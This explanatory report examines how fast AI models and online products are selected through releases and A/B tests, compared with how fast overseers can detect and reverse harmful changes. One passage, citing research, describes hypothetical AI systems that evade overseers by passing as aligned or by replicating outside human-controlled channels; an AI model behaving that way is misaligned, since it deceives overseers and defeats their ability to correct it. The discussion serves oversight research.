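# How fast AI systems are selected, and how fast people can respond

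## What is a selection cycle, and what is an overseer's reaction time?

Companies that build artificial intelligence constantly test new versions of their products against old ones and keep whichever score better. A selection cycle is one round of this process, in which a person or a program produces variants, compares them, keeps some and drops the rest. A variant can be a model, a set of written instructions, a rule for ranking videos, or the design of an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks rather than only answering questions). Some cycles take months, while others take minutes and no person looks at the comparison.

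An overseer is a person or body, such as the developer, an outside auditor or a government regulator, that can stop or reverse a change. Reaction time is the time between a harmful change taking effect and an overseer stopping or reversing it. Researchers disagree about what happens when selection cycles become much shorter than reaction times.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a model as a computer program, often produced by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation to set how the model should behave, and users normally don't see it. A release makes a version available to users. An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results. A rollback returns users to an earlier version.

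### Variation, inheritance, retention

The idea of selection comes from biology. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry lists: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents pass their success on, at least in part, to their offspring. These principles don't refer to genes or living things. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety builds on that fact in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he argues that anything that varies, resembles its predecessors and spreads at different rates will evolve. One of his examples is the web browser, which went from Mosaic to Chrome in a few decades.

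An invented furniture shop with a chat assistant on its website illustrates the three principles. The staff create variation by writing two versions of the system prompt. One tells the assistant to answer questions about orders and returns, and the other adds a sentence asking for short answers. For a week the staff run an A/B test and score each version by the share of chats that end without the customer asking for a person. The short-answer version scores 71 per cent and the other scores 68, so the staff keep the short-answer version and delete the other, which is differential retention. The next Monday they write two new versions by editing last week's winner, which is inheritance. Inheritance links the separate tests into a lineage, a chain of versions each derived from the one before.

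The same scheme fits whole models. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as inheritance, new mixtures of training data as the source of variation, and benchmark scores as the means of selection, because high scorers attract users and money. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal version, in which a lineage that does well in deployment is more likely to become the base for further training. This last step is a fairly safe assumption, not a measured result.

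Cycle time is how long one selection cycle takes, which is a week in the furniture shop. It matters because change accumulates per cycle, not per day. A shorter cycle can also be an advantage by itself. In an example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two variants leave the same number of offspring, but one reproduces twice as fast and takes over. By the same logic, a prompt template that teams copy every day will crowd out an equally good one that they copy every other day.

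### Selection without anyone intending the result

A selection process can produce an outcome without anyone wanting it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with twenty agents that ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts. The agents solved sums with five-digit numbers. Each started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

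At first, the average agent in the token market wrote 309 tokens per answer and so lost 209 units a round, a rate that bankrupts an agent in the fifth round. Agents that wrote shorter answers lasted longer, so their prompts were copied. After 25 rounds, the average answer was down to 160 tokens and accuracy had dropped from 37 to 10 per cent. In the market with fines, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent.

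The researchers never told the agents the payment rule and gave them no feedback or memory, so the agents could not have been cutting corners on purpose. The token market put no price on accuracy, but accuracy still fell because the model gets long sums right by writing out the working. Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents.

Selection favours systems that score well, along with whatever traits they happen to have, whereas a designer chooses a trait, builds it in, and can explain why. Real AI development mixes the two. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes future systems as the product of both human engineering and how well earlier systems propagated their descendants. Selection can also happen outside a company. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) include selection by the people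 who deploy and use agents among the pressures that can produce undesirable behaviour.

The score is usually a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for what people want, as clicks are for interest. The furniture shop wants to solve customers' problems, but solved problems are hard to count, so it counts chats that end without the customer asking for a person. That count also includes customers who give up in disgust. Pilgrim and colleagues connect their result to Goodhart's law, the observation that optimizing hard for a proxy can weaken its link to the goal it stands for.

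Drift is a gradual change in behaviour across successive versions that nobody decided on. Biologists use the word differently, for changes in a population that come from chance alone. Selection on a proxy metric is one cause of drift, as the token market illustrates. The way people or programs produce new variants may be another. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a control without money, removing two agents at random each round, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, the change was not statistically significant, but they could not rule out that the model rewriting the prompts tends to make them more elaborate.

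### The five steps of reaction time

This report divides reaction time into five steps to make it easier to see how long each part takes: detect, diagnose, decide, act and verify. Incident-response guides divide the process differently. NIST, the US standards institute, uses three stages (detect, respond, recover). *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for restricting or withdrawing AI models after release, uses four, starting with preparation.

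Suppose that, after some months of weekly tests at the furniture shop, the winning wording contains the sentence "Answer only what the customer asks." It goes live for everyone at 9:00 on a Monday. The assistant stops telling customers, unless they ask, that they must register a return within 14 days, and people near the end of that period start to miss the deadline.

Detecting the fault takes 54 hours. The team's dashboard looks excellent that week because chats are shorter and fewer customers ask for a person. The first warning comes on Wednesday at 15:00 from the returns desk, where a clerk has turned away an unusual number of late parcels. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a guide for engineers who run large online services, starts the clock when customers first feel the effect, even if the monitoring missed it. It ranks time to detect as the most important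 measure for any incident that a person has to fix by hand.

Diagnosis, or finding out what is wrong, takes another 24 hours. The team checks the returns page, asks the company that supplies the model whether it has changed anything, and finally compares chats from before and after Monday. It finds the sentence by Thursday at 15:00.

The decision takes 19 hours because a rollback would also undo a correction to delivery dates that went out in the same release, and the only manager who can approve a rollback does not answer until Friday at 10:00. Because of delays like this, *Deployment Corrections* recommends settling in advance who has the authority to act, and letting some restrictions trigger automatically where a failure develops quickly. The decision is harder for a large AI developer because withdrawing a model can break other companies' products.

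Acting takes one hour. The old wording is back on the website by Friday at 11:00.

Verifying the rollback takes 24 hours. Someone reads a sample of Friday's chats and notices that the phone app is still using a stored copy of the faulty wording. The harm continues until the team clears that copy on Saturday at 11:00. The whole reaction takes 122 hours, including one hour for the rollback.

People can react much faster when they already have an alarm for the right problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) measures three lags: from an AI agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. In its example, an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was stopped 2.5 hours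 after that, so even with a good alarm, most of the delay came after the review began.

The furniture shop's five-day reaction time is tolerable only because it tests weekly, so the team removes the faulty wording before the next round begins on Monday. With daily cycles, five more rounds would have built on that wording, and the team would have to discard all five to return to the last good version.

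### Two hypotheses about speed

On one view, here called the outrunning hypothesis, fast selection cycles let AI systems change before overseers can respond. The basic reason, according to Hendrycks, is that what counts in evolution is "not absolute time, but the number of generations that pass". He expects that many generations of AI systems could fit into minutes. The AI researcher Luc Steels, in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming".

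Human attention does not speed up to match. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident would take almost two years, though the researchers say a company could plausibly work faster in an emergency. Governments are slower still. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Systems improve rapidly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so a regulator can act too early and entrench measures that do not work, or wait and leave people exposed. A late reaction may also fail to undo the damage. The customers who missed their 14 days are a mild example, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses agents whose actions are irreversible, so a rollback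 comes too late.

The rival view, the feedback hypothesis, is that many short, visible cycles give overseers more chances to notice a bad change and reverse it. Each step is small, so a fault does less harm before the next check, and the team has fewer changes to search through when it looks for the cause. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes a related case for "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a series of gradually better systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safe. A speaker in a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship centre, wanted smaller steps and a tighter feedback loop as models grow more capable, but said it was not yet obvious how to do this. The argument suits a company that earns money from deployment, and Frazier and Reslan (2026) discuss it as a sometimes controversial approach in the podcast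 episode *Scaling Laws*. The argument also concerns successive public releases, so applying it to cycles of a few minutes needs further justification.

Still, the feedback hypothesis has important support. People currently decide which AI systems to deploy, fund and replicate, as *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out, and a bad lineage ends when they stop copying it. How long people keep this control depends on whether AI stays in a breeder scenario, where people set the criteria and control the copying, or moves into an ecosystem scenario, where no one does.

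The two camps mostly agree that AI selection can be fast. They disagree about whether anyone reviews each cycle and whether a review would reveal the harm. If the furniture shop's staff had read fifty chats after every test, more frequent tests would have given them more chances to notice the missing deadline. Instead, they watched the closing rate, which went up.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even people who control the breeding of AI systems can judge complex ones only by outward behaviour, which limits their chances of finding rare catastrophic failures. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* considers a harsher case, in which overseers restrict the copying of systems that they judge to be self-directed. Two types of system avoid this penalty, each at some disadvantage to itself. One passes as aligned, and the other replicates outside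 the channels that people control. An overseer who looked only at the systems that fail the test would miss both types, even by checking every cycle.

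## How often do deployed AI models change, and who is told?

An overseer who wants to check every selection cycle has to know when the system has changed, which is hard to know with the large chat models. ChatGPT, for example, has several parts, and OpenAI can replace any of them without changing the name on the screen.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and, according to its *Model Release Notes*, changed the model in ChatGPT five times between 10 January and 10 February 2026. It cut the reasoning version's thinking time, rewrote the instructions that give the quicker version its personality, cut the thinking time again, restored some of it, and then updated the quicker version's style. By mid-February, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT at New Year had results for a version that was no longer in use.

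Some changes to a deployed model's behaviour are silent updates, which nobody tells the model's users about.

### What can change under one name

Launching a new model is the least frequent of these changes and the most advertised, since the developer wants customers to try it. Between launches, developers often keep training a model and replace it with a newer snapshot (a frozen copy of the model at one stage of its training) under the same name. OpenAI logged six such updates to GPT-4o, for a long time ChatGPT's main model, from 12 August 2024 to 25 April 2025, an average of one every 51 days.

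An announcement can contain very little information, though. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the new GPT-4o, based on experiments and feedback, but that it could not say exactly how the answers differed because measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. OpenAI therefore knew that the new version had done better in comparisons, but not which of its traits were responsible.

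Two people can also get different versions of a model on the same day. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on the free and Go plans. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the old main model and got the new behaviour only after using up their message allowance, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's notes.

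The system prompt can change much faster, because rewriting it takes no training. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (Breunig, 2025) examines the prompts for two successive Claude models from Anthropic. The older prompt included short instructions against well-known mistakes, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". The newer prompt dropped them, and the newer model answered the strawberry question correctly without help. Breunig thinks the instructions are quick fixes that Anthropic adds while it works on a more robust one, and removes once the next model no longer needs them.

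Anthropic is the only major laboratory that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. According to its *System prompts* page, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions for other chats, including all those with web search on. OpenAI announces some prompt changes, such as the new personality for GPT-5.2, but describes the intended effect without giving the wording.

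Safety filters are separate programs that screen requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the filters catch. Anthropic tells the user each time this happens, and said it happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It had set the filters to catch too much rather than too little, and planned to refine them as fast as it could after launch, but gave no schedule. A user who sees the notice less often in July than in June can't tell whether the filters or their own questions have changed.

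Routing means choosing which model answers each message. After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI used a router to send sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to its slower reasoning models. In October it retrained the quicker model, GPT-5 Instant, and began sending these conversations to that model instead. ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. This is weaker disclosure than Anthropic's notice, since most people won't think to ask. Routing also depends on how much a person uses the product. From March 2026, paying users who hit their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

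Finally, providers can change the software that runs the model, or its settings. They usually don't announce these changes, so it is hard to estimate how often they happen. OpenAI says it periodically adjusts thinking time based on continuing experiments. On 10 January 2026 it shortened thinking at two settings of GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster answers. It also mistakenly shortened thinking at the Extended setting, which people choose when they want the model to think for longer, and did not restore it until 4 February, 25 days later. The change first appears in OpenAI's release notes in the entry for 4 February, along with the correction.

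In June 2025, five weeks after withdrawing an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The snapshot had been live for less than a week, and the notes list its removal but not its release.

Disclosure rules would probably solve only part of the problem. A rule could have made OpenAI announce the o4-mini snapshot, but not the shorter Extended setting, because OpenAI had not meant to change that setting and presumably did not know that it had.

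### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Outsiders have tried to detect changes in deployed models by testing them. The best-known attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's two main models, on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Many users already suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse, and this drop seemed to prove it.

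The other results were mixed. *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*, a newsletter summary of the study, reports that GPT-3.5 improved on the prime test over the same three months, from about 50 per cent to 76 per cent. GPT-4 gave a helpful reply to 21 per cent of sensitive or harmful requests in March and only 5 per cent in June, a change a safety team would want. Both models' code ran less often in June, but the researchers checked only whether the code ran, not whether it was correct.

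In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected to the prime test. They distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do if prompted well, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. Capability comes mostly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, while behaviour comes from fine-tuning, which is cheap, so developers do it regularly. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore expect behaviour to shift a lot between March and June while capability stayed about the same.

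They also pointed out that the test, as first posted, contained only prime numbers. A model could get full marks by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without doing any arithmetic. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime, the models did far better. The apparent loss of ability was a change in which answer the models tended to give. The 51 per cent may have the same explanation, since a model that always gives the same answer scores about half on an even mix of primes and composites.

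The objection seems right, but it doesn't make the change harmless. A company that had built a product around GPT-4's behavior in March may have had to rewrite its prompts in June, regardless of what the model could still do. Chen and colleagues correctly detected a change, which is the first of the five steps of reaction time, but many readers got the second step, diagnosis, wrong. Researchers have since built better statistical tests for detecting changes from outside, but detecting a change does not by itself show what kind of change it is.

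### What a dated snapshot guarantees

Chen and colleagues could make the comparison because OpenAI had kept both versions available as dated snapshots through its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. In the same months, Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI responded to the complaints by saying that the API did not change without notice and that the models there were static. Willison (2023) immediately noticed that Kilpatrick had not mentioned ChatGPT, which Willison suspected was updated much more often.

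A dated snapshot is a model version with its date in its name, such as "claude-opus-4-1-20250805". The provider promises developers that the model behind that name won't change. Most people use the chat apps, which come with no similar promise. Developers get this stability only if their software uses a dated name. When OpenAI pointed "chatgpt-4o-latest" at its newest GPT-4o snapshot in March 2025, software that called that name got the new model that day without anyone editing the software.

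The promise doesn't cover safety filters either. Anthropic can tighten or loosen Fable 5's filters without changing the model, and it warns developers on its *Claude Fable 5* page that they have to handle refusals by the filters when they use the API.

The promise also expires. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and retired it exactly a year later. Requests to it now return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, although researchers can apply for continued access. The company promises only that it won't retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, which is also one year after its release. A year is short for an auditor who wants to keep an old version unchanged as a fixed baseline for comparison with every later one.

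Versions disappear much sooner from the chat apps. GPT-5.1 lasted 118 days in ChatGPT. When OpenAI retired it in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued with a newer model. OpenAI gave users 90 days' final notice for o3, 30 for GPT-4.5 and 15 for GPT-4o.

### How long between new models

New models are the easiest changes to count, but published counts disagree. The table shows the number of days between public releases of successive versions in four model lineages. Most of the dates come from the companies' notes and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

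| Lineage | Versions | Days from each version to the next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, numbered GPT models | GPT-4 (March 2023), 4o, 4.5, 5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 (July 2026) | 426, 290, 161, 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus | 3 (March 2024), 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 (July 2026) | 444, 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 |
| Google, Gemini Pro | 1.0 (December 2023), 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3, 3.1 (February 2026) | 64, 356, 48, 238, 93 |
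| Google, Gemini Flash | 1.5 (May 2024), 2.0, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 (September 2026) | 261, 77, 244, 153, 63, 23, 20 |

OpenAI and Anthropic once took more than a year between versions and now take about two months. In a single summer, Google's Flash releases sped up while releases of its larger Pro line slowed. By September, successive Flash models were three weeks apart, and Pro had gone more than six months without a release.

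The measured gap between releases depends heavily on which models are counted, even within one company. Anthropic's last three gaps between Opus releases average 56 days. Across all sizes of Claude, Anthropic released a new model on at least nine dates between 5 February and 1 September 2026, or one every 26 days on average. The table leaves out OpenAI's separate reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, as well as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1. Including them would shorten OpenAI's gaps in 2024 and 2025.

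Releases in the autumn of 2026 were also hard to count. Google made four Gemini 4 models generally available between 13 October and 18 November. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, described this pace as still accelerating. Two of the four, Hydrogen and Neon, are adaptations of a third, Carbon, so someone counting only new generations might count one or two releases, while a catalogue would list four. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, one of its cheaper models, on 26 October and two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November.

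Counts for the whole industry vary even more. *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (Keenable, 2026) uses a tracker of ten laboratories and reports that releases quadrupled in two years. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts only flagship models, from seven laboratories, and reports average gaps between releases of 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Neither is a careful dataset, but both show a steep rise in the rate of releases.

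The 23 flagships that Segreto counted in half a year average one every eight days across the industry, but about one every 55 days per laboratory, which is close to the pace of OpenAI and Anthropic in the table. The industry-wide gap between releases is short partly because several companies are now releasing at once.

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its index of capabilities for roughly a year, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. The average leader now stays on top for 41 days, according to *The AI Colander* by the investor Tunguz (2026). Keenable also cites a separate count of benchmark leaders, in which the gap between one leader and the next shrank from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then lengthened to 28 by July 2026. Tunguz finds that large jumps in score come about three and a half months apart, and that the overall release rate has been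 flat since November 2025. This does not necessarily contradict Segreto, because Tunguz's data start after most of the rise had happened.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) runs its analysis in several ways, including once with only record-setting models and once with every mainline numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also smooths the scores between record-setting releases, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress even when the pace of progress hasn't changed.

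How far a lineage can drift depends on how many cycles it goes through, so the relevant interval for drift is the time between a model and its own successor, currently three weeks to three months. For an auditor who has to test every important model, the relevant interval is the time between important releases across the whole industry, which is about a week.

### Why frequent release is selection

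A release is a selection cycle only if something determines which versions continue. Users, benchmarks and revenue all do this, and the clearest case is Google in the summer of 2026.

Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reports that changing a small Flash model takes less computing power than changing a Pro model, so several of Google's teams could try different approaches in parallel and produce more Flash variants. Each new Flash model also built on the one before, which is a form of inheritance. Google discarded internal candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had expected to release in June, because they did not improve enough on Flash. Counts of public models leave out such discarded candidates, so they understate how much selection occurs.

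Revenue was another reason for Google to keep improving a cheap, fast model rather than a larger one. Google's API traffic rose from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter while computing power remained scarce. Shao also mentions the possibility that Google's new automated methods work better on small models.

Users influence which models stay available, partly by leaving. Tunguz, an investor, roughly estimates that models keep between high single digits and about 40 per cent of their customers over the first months, against about 90 per cent for ordinary business software. OpenAI also cites usage and user preference when explaining its decisions. It retired o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT as older models with limited usage, and kept the August 2024 version of GPT-4o because users preferred it.

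Benchmarks tend to measure skills that are easy to score. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which laboratories have deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had little early data for it. Models may not have improved as quickly at tasks whose results are hard to check.

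A model's traits can also reappear in a new model that was not built from it. Google says that Gemini 4 Argon, which followed Gemini 3.8 Flash in October, is not a modification of any earlier model, so a fault in the Flash models could not have passed to it directly. But a company that starts again will probably reuse some of its training data, its tests and its engineers' ideas about what a good answer looks like, and a habit could survive that way.

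Some traits spread because they help a model score well, whatever else they do. Gemini 3.8 Flash takes more steps on hard problems than its predecessor, and Google advertises this as working harder. According to Shao, Artificial Analysis found that at a high reasoning setting it cost about 40 per cent more per task than Gemini 3.7 Flash, mainly because it wrote 30 per cent more. Google charged the same price per token for both. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, agents paid for every token, and those that wrote at length went bankrupt. Google's customers pay for the tokens, so a model that writes more can rise in the rankings and bring in more money per task. Google may well have wanted this, but the same pressure would have favoured longer answers even if nobody had.

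## What does continuous A/B testing select for?

Companies also make small changes to their online services every day, such as a new weight in a ranking formula or a notification that arrives an hour later, and they usually use A/B tests to choose among them. Most of the published evidence on the results concerns recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each person sees.

### One test, step by step

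A hypothetical video app shows each user a ranked list of videos. An engineer thinks people would watch more if the ranking gave extra weight to videos their friends had finished. The current ranking is the control, and the engineer's version is the treatment.

The app assigns users to the two rankings at random, so any later difference between the groups comes from the ranking or from luck. The assignment can fail without anyone noticing. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that should have divided users equally but put 821,588 in one group and 815,482 in the other. Luck would produce a split that uneven in about two of every million tests, so a careful company throws the result away. The news site Upworthy, which chose headlines by A/B test, may have split its readers wrongly in 7,004 tests between June 2013 and January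 2014, or 22 per cent of the tests in its archive. *Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) reported the fault ten years later.

At first, only a small share of users gets the treatment. According to Kohavi and colleagues, the testing systems at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft update a scorecard about every 15 minutes and automatically stop the test if an important measure gets much worse. If nothing has gone wrong after several hours, the system shows the treatment to more users.

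The company then collects one to two weeks of data. A test often includes more than a million people, because most effects are tiny and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users. The system calculates over 1,000 metrics, from page views to crash rates, but the decision depends on one or a few. The video app launches a treatment if minutes watched per user rise by more than luck can plausibly explain.

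The engineer's ranking wins the test by 0.1 per cent, so everyone now gets it and it becomes the control for the next test. A ranking that is 0.1 per cent better replaces the old one as completely as a ranking that is twice as good.

### Thousands of launches a year

By 2020, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were each running more than 20,000 tests a year. The figure is approximate, because a company that expands a test from 1 to 5 to 10 per cent of users can count it as one test or three. Most ideas fail to improve the metric. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) reported that at Microsoft about a third of ideas improved it, a third made no clear difference and a third made it worse. For search engines, Kohavi and colleagues put the failure rate at 80 to 90 per cent. Even if only one test in ten succeeded, 20,000 tests would produce 2,000 launches a year, more than five a day.

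Nobody designs the product that continuous A/B testing produces. Each engineer knows about a few changes, and a visitor to Bing, Google or LinkedIn takes part in tens of tests at once. Each test compares a change with the current version, which already contains all the earlier winners. Kohavi and colleagues see this as a strength, because people are bad at predicting which ideas will work. For example, Microsoft's staff gave low priority to a small change in Bing's ad titles that took days to program and turned out to be worth more than $100 million a year.

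The same process can also produce a result nobody would have chosen. Suppose the video app runs 500 tests a year and launches the 100 winners, each of which adds 0.1 per cent to minutes watched. Forty of them find videos that people like better, and each produces a 0.05 per cent relative increase in the share of users who would say in the evening that their time on the app was well spent. The other sixty make the app harder to leave, for example by starting the next video sooner, and each produces a 0.1 per cent relative decrease in that share. The app never asks users this question, so all 100 winners look alike on the scorecard.

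Over the year, minutes watched grow by a factor of 1.001^100, or about 1.105, so someone who watched 40 minutes a day now watches 44. The share of users who think their time was well spent is multiplied by 1.0005^40 × 0.999^60, or about 0.961, so it falls from 60 per cent to 57.6 per cent.

Asking the question in every test would not have helped much. One bad change lowers the share from 60 per cent to 59.94. By the usual rule of thumb (sixteen times the variance, divided by the square of the difference), a test needs almost 11 million answers in each group to detect a drop that small. Detecting the whole year's drop takes only about 7,000 answers in each group, but the people in one group must still be using last year's version.

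The direction of the drift depends on the mix of winners. If two-thirds of the winners had been improvements that users liked, the share would have stayed at about 60 per cent.

### The winner's curse

The gain of 10.5 per cent assumes that each test measures its effect correctly. The measured effects of winners are too high on average, because a company picks them partly because their measurements were lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the engineer tries ten new rankings that have no effect, and each measurement has a typical error of 0.1 per cent, the best of the ten will still appear to add about 0.15 per cent on average.

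*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several ways of measuring the exaggeration. Suppose 5.0 per cent of readers would really click headline A and 5.2 per cent would click headline B, but a noisy test measures 5.5 per cent for A and 5.1 per cent for B. An editor who launches A would expect a rate of 5.5 per cent, which is 0.5 percentage points above A's true rate and 0.3 points above the true rate of B, the better headline.

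The bias grows when measurements are noisier or the bar for launching is higher, and shrinks when true effects are large. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta think the problem matters more as products mature and the remaining improvements get smaller (*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, 2026). Running fewer, better-designed tests could help, but they don't want to lose testing capacity, so they discount the results instead. In the simplest version, the company multiplies each measured gain by v/(v + σ²), where v is the variance of true effects, estimated from past tests, and σ² is the variance of the test's error. If the two variances are equal, the company counts half the measured gain.

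Mudd and colleagues checked a refined version of this discount on 167 Meta tests that the company had repeated on new users. The discount narrowed the gap between the original and repeat results by 21 per cent. Kohavi and colleagues describe a simpler remedy, in which a team reruns a winning test and gets credit only for the result of the second run.

Both corrections improve the company's estimate of its gains, but neither measures side effects. Some launches harm users and gain the company nothing, because a ranking that won by luck adds no minutes but can still have side effects.

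### What engagement metrics favour

Minutes, clicks and comments record what people do (their revealed preferences), which can differ from what they say they want to see (their stated preferences). The mix of good and bad test winners in a real product depends on how often the two conflict.

Facebook is a well-documented case. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would encourage "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family, and said he expected time on the site to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, found that the company had another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

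Facebook gave a like one point, a reaction emoji five and a significant comment 30, and adjusted the scores for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, four significant comments outscored a hundred likes, and people write many comments when they argue. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising the site or fighting about race.

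Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. That summer, the company's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians adapted as well. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. *The sterile society* (Yong, Groome and Tan, 2026) argues that recommendation algorithms and language models speed up this kind of loop, because the most engaging outputs of one cycle become inputs to the next and variety shrinks. The article presents no measurements, but the Polish team's estimate is consistent with its argument.

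Zuckerberg chose the MSI goal himself rather than through A/B testing, but it then became a criterion for selecting other changes. In 2020 a team proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Early tests of the removal on civic and health posts had reduced false content. According to the team leader's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this more widely but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, three years after the unfavourable surveys, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on comments and shares for political posts.

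The documents don't show how much of the anger came from the ranking. Publishers who complained had lost traffic, and a Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed.

A harmful rule can also persist when it doesn't increase engagement. Facebook's ranking treated an "angry" reaction as worth five likes, and Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post report, says the damage lasted three years. When the company set the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active. An earlier test of a zero weight would probably have shown that removing it didn't reduce activity.

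To measure the effect of ranking alone, researchers have to separate it from people's choices about whom to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown first, using a browser extension, and the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

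The table shows how posts from Twitter's ranking differed from the latest posts. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings of the latest posts vary. Participants answered some questions only for political posts.

| Rating | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | not asked | +0.24 |
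| Hostility to the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the latest posts. On political posts, therefore, revealed and stated preferences conflicted, while for posts in general people said they slightly preferred the ranked ones. The researchers had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether users come back. The survey covered happiness, anger, anxiety and sadness, and readers felt more of all four.

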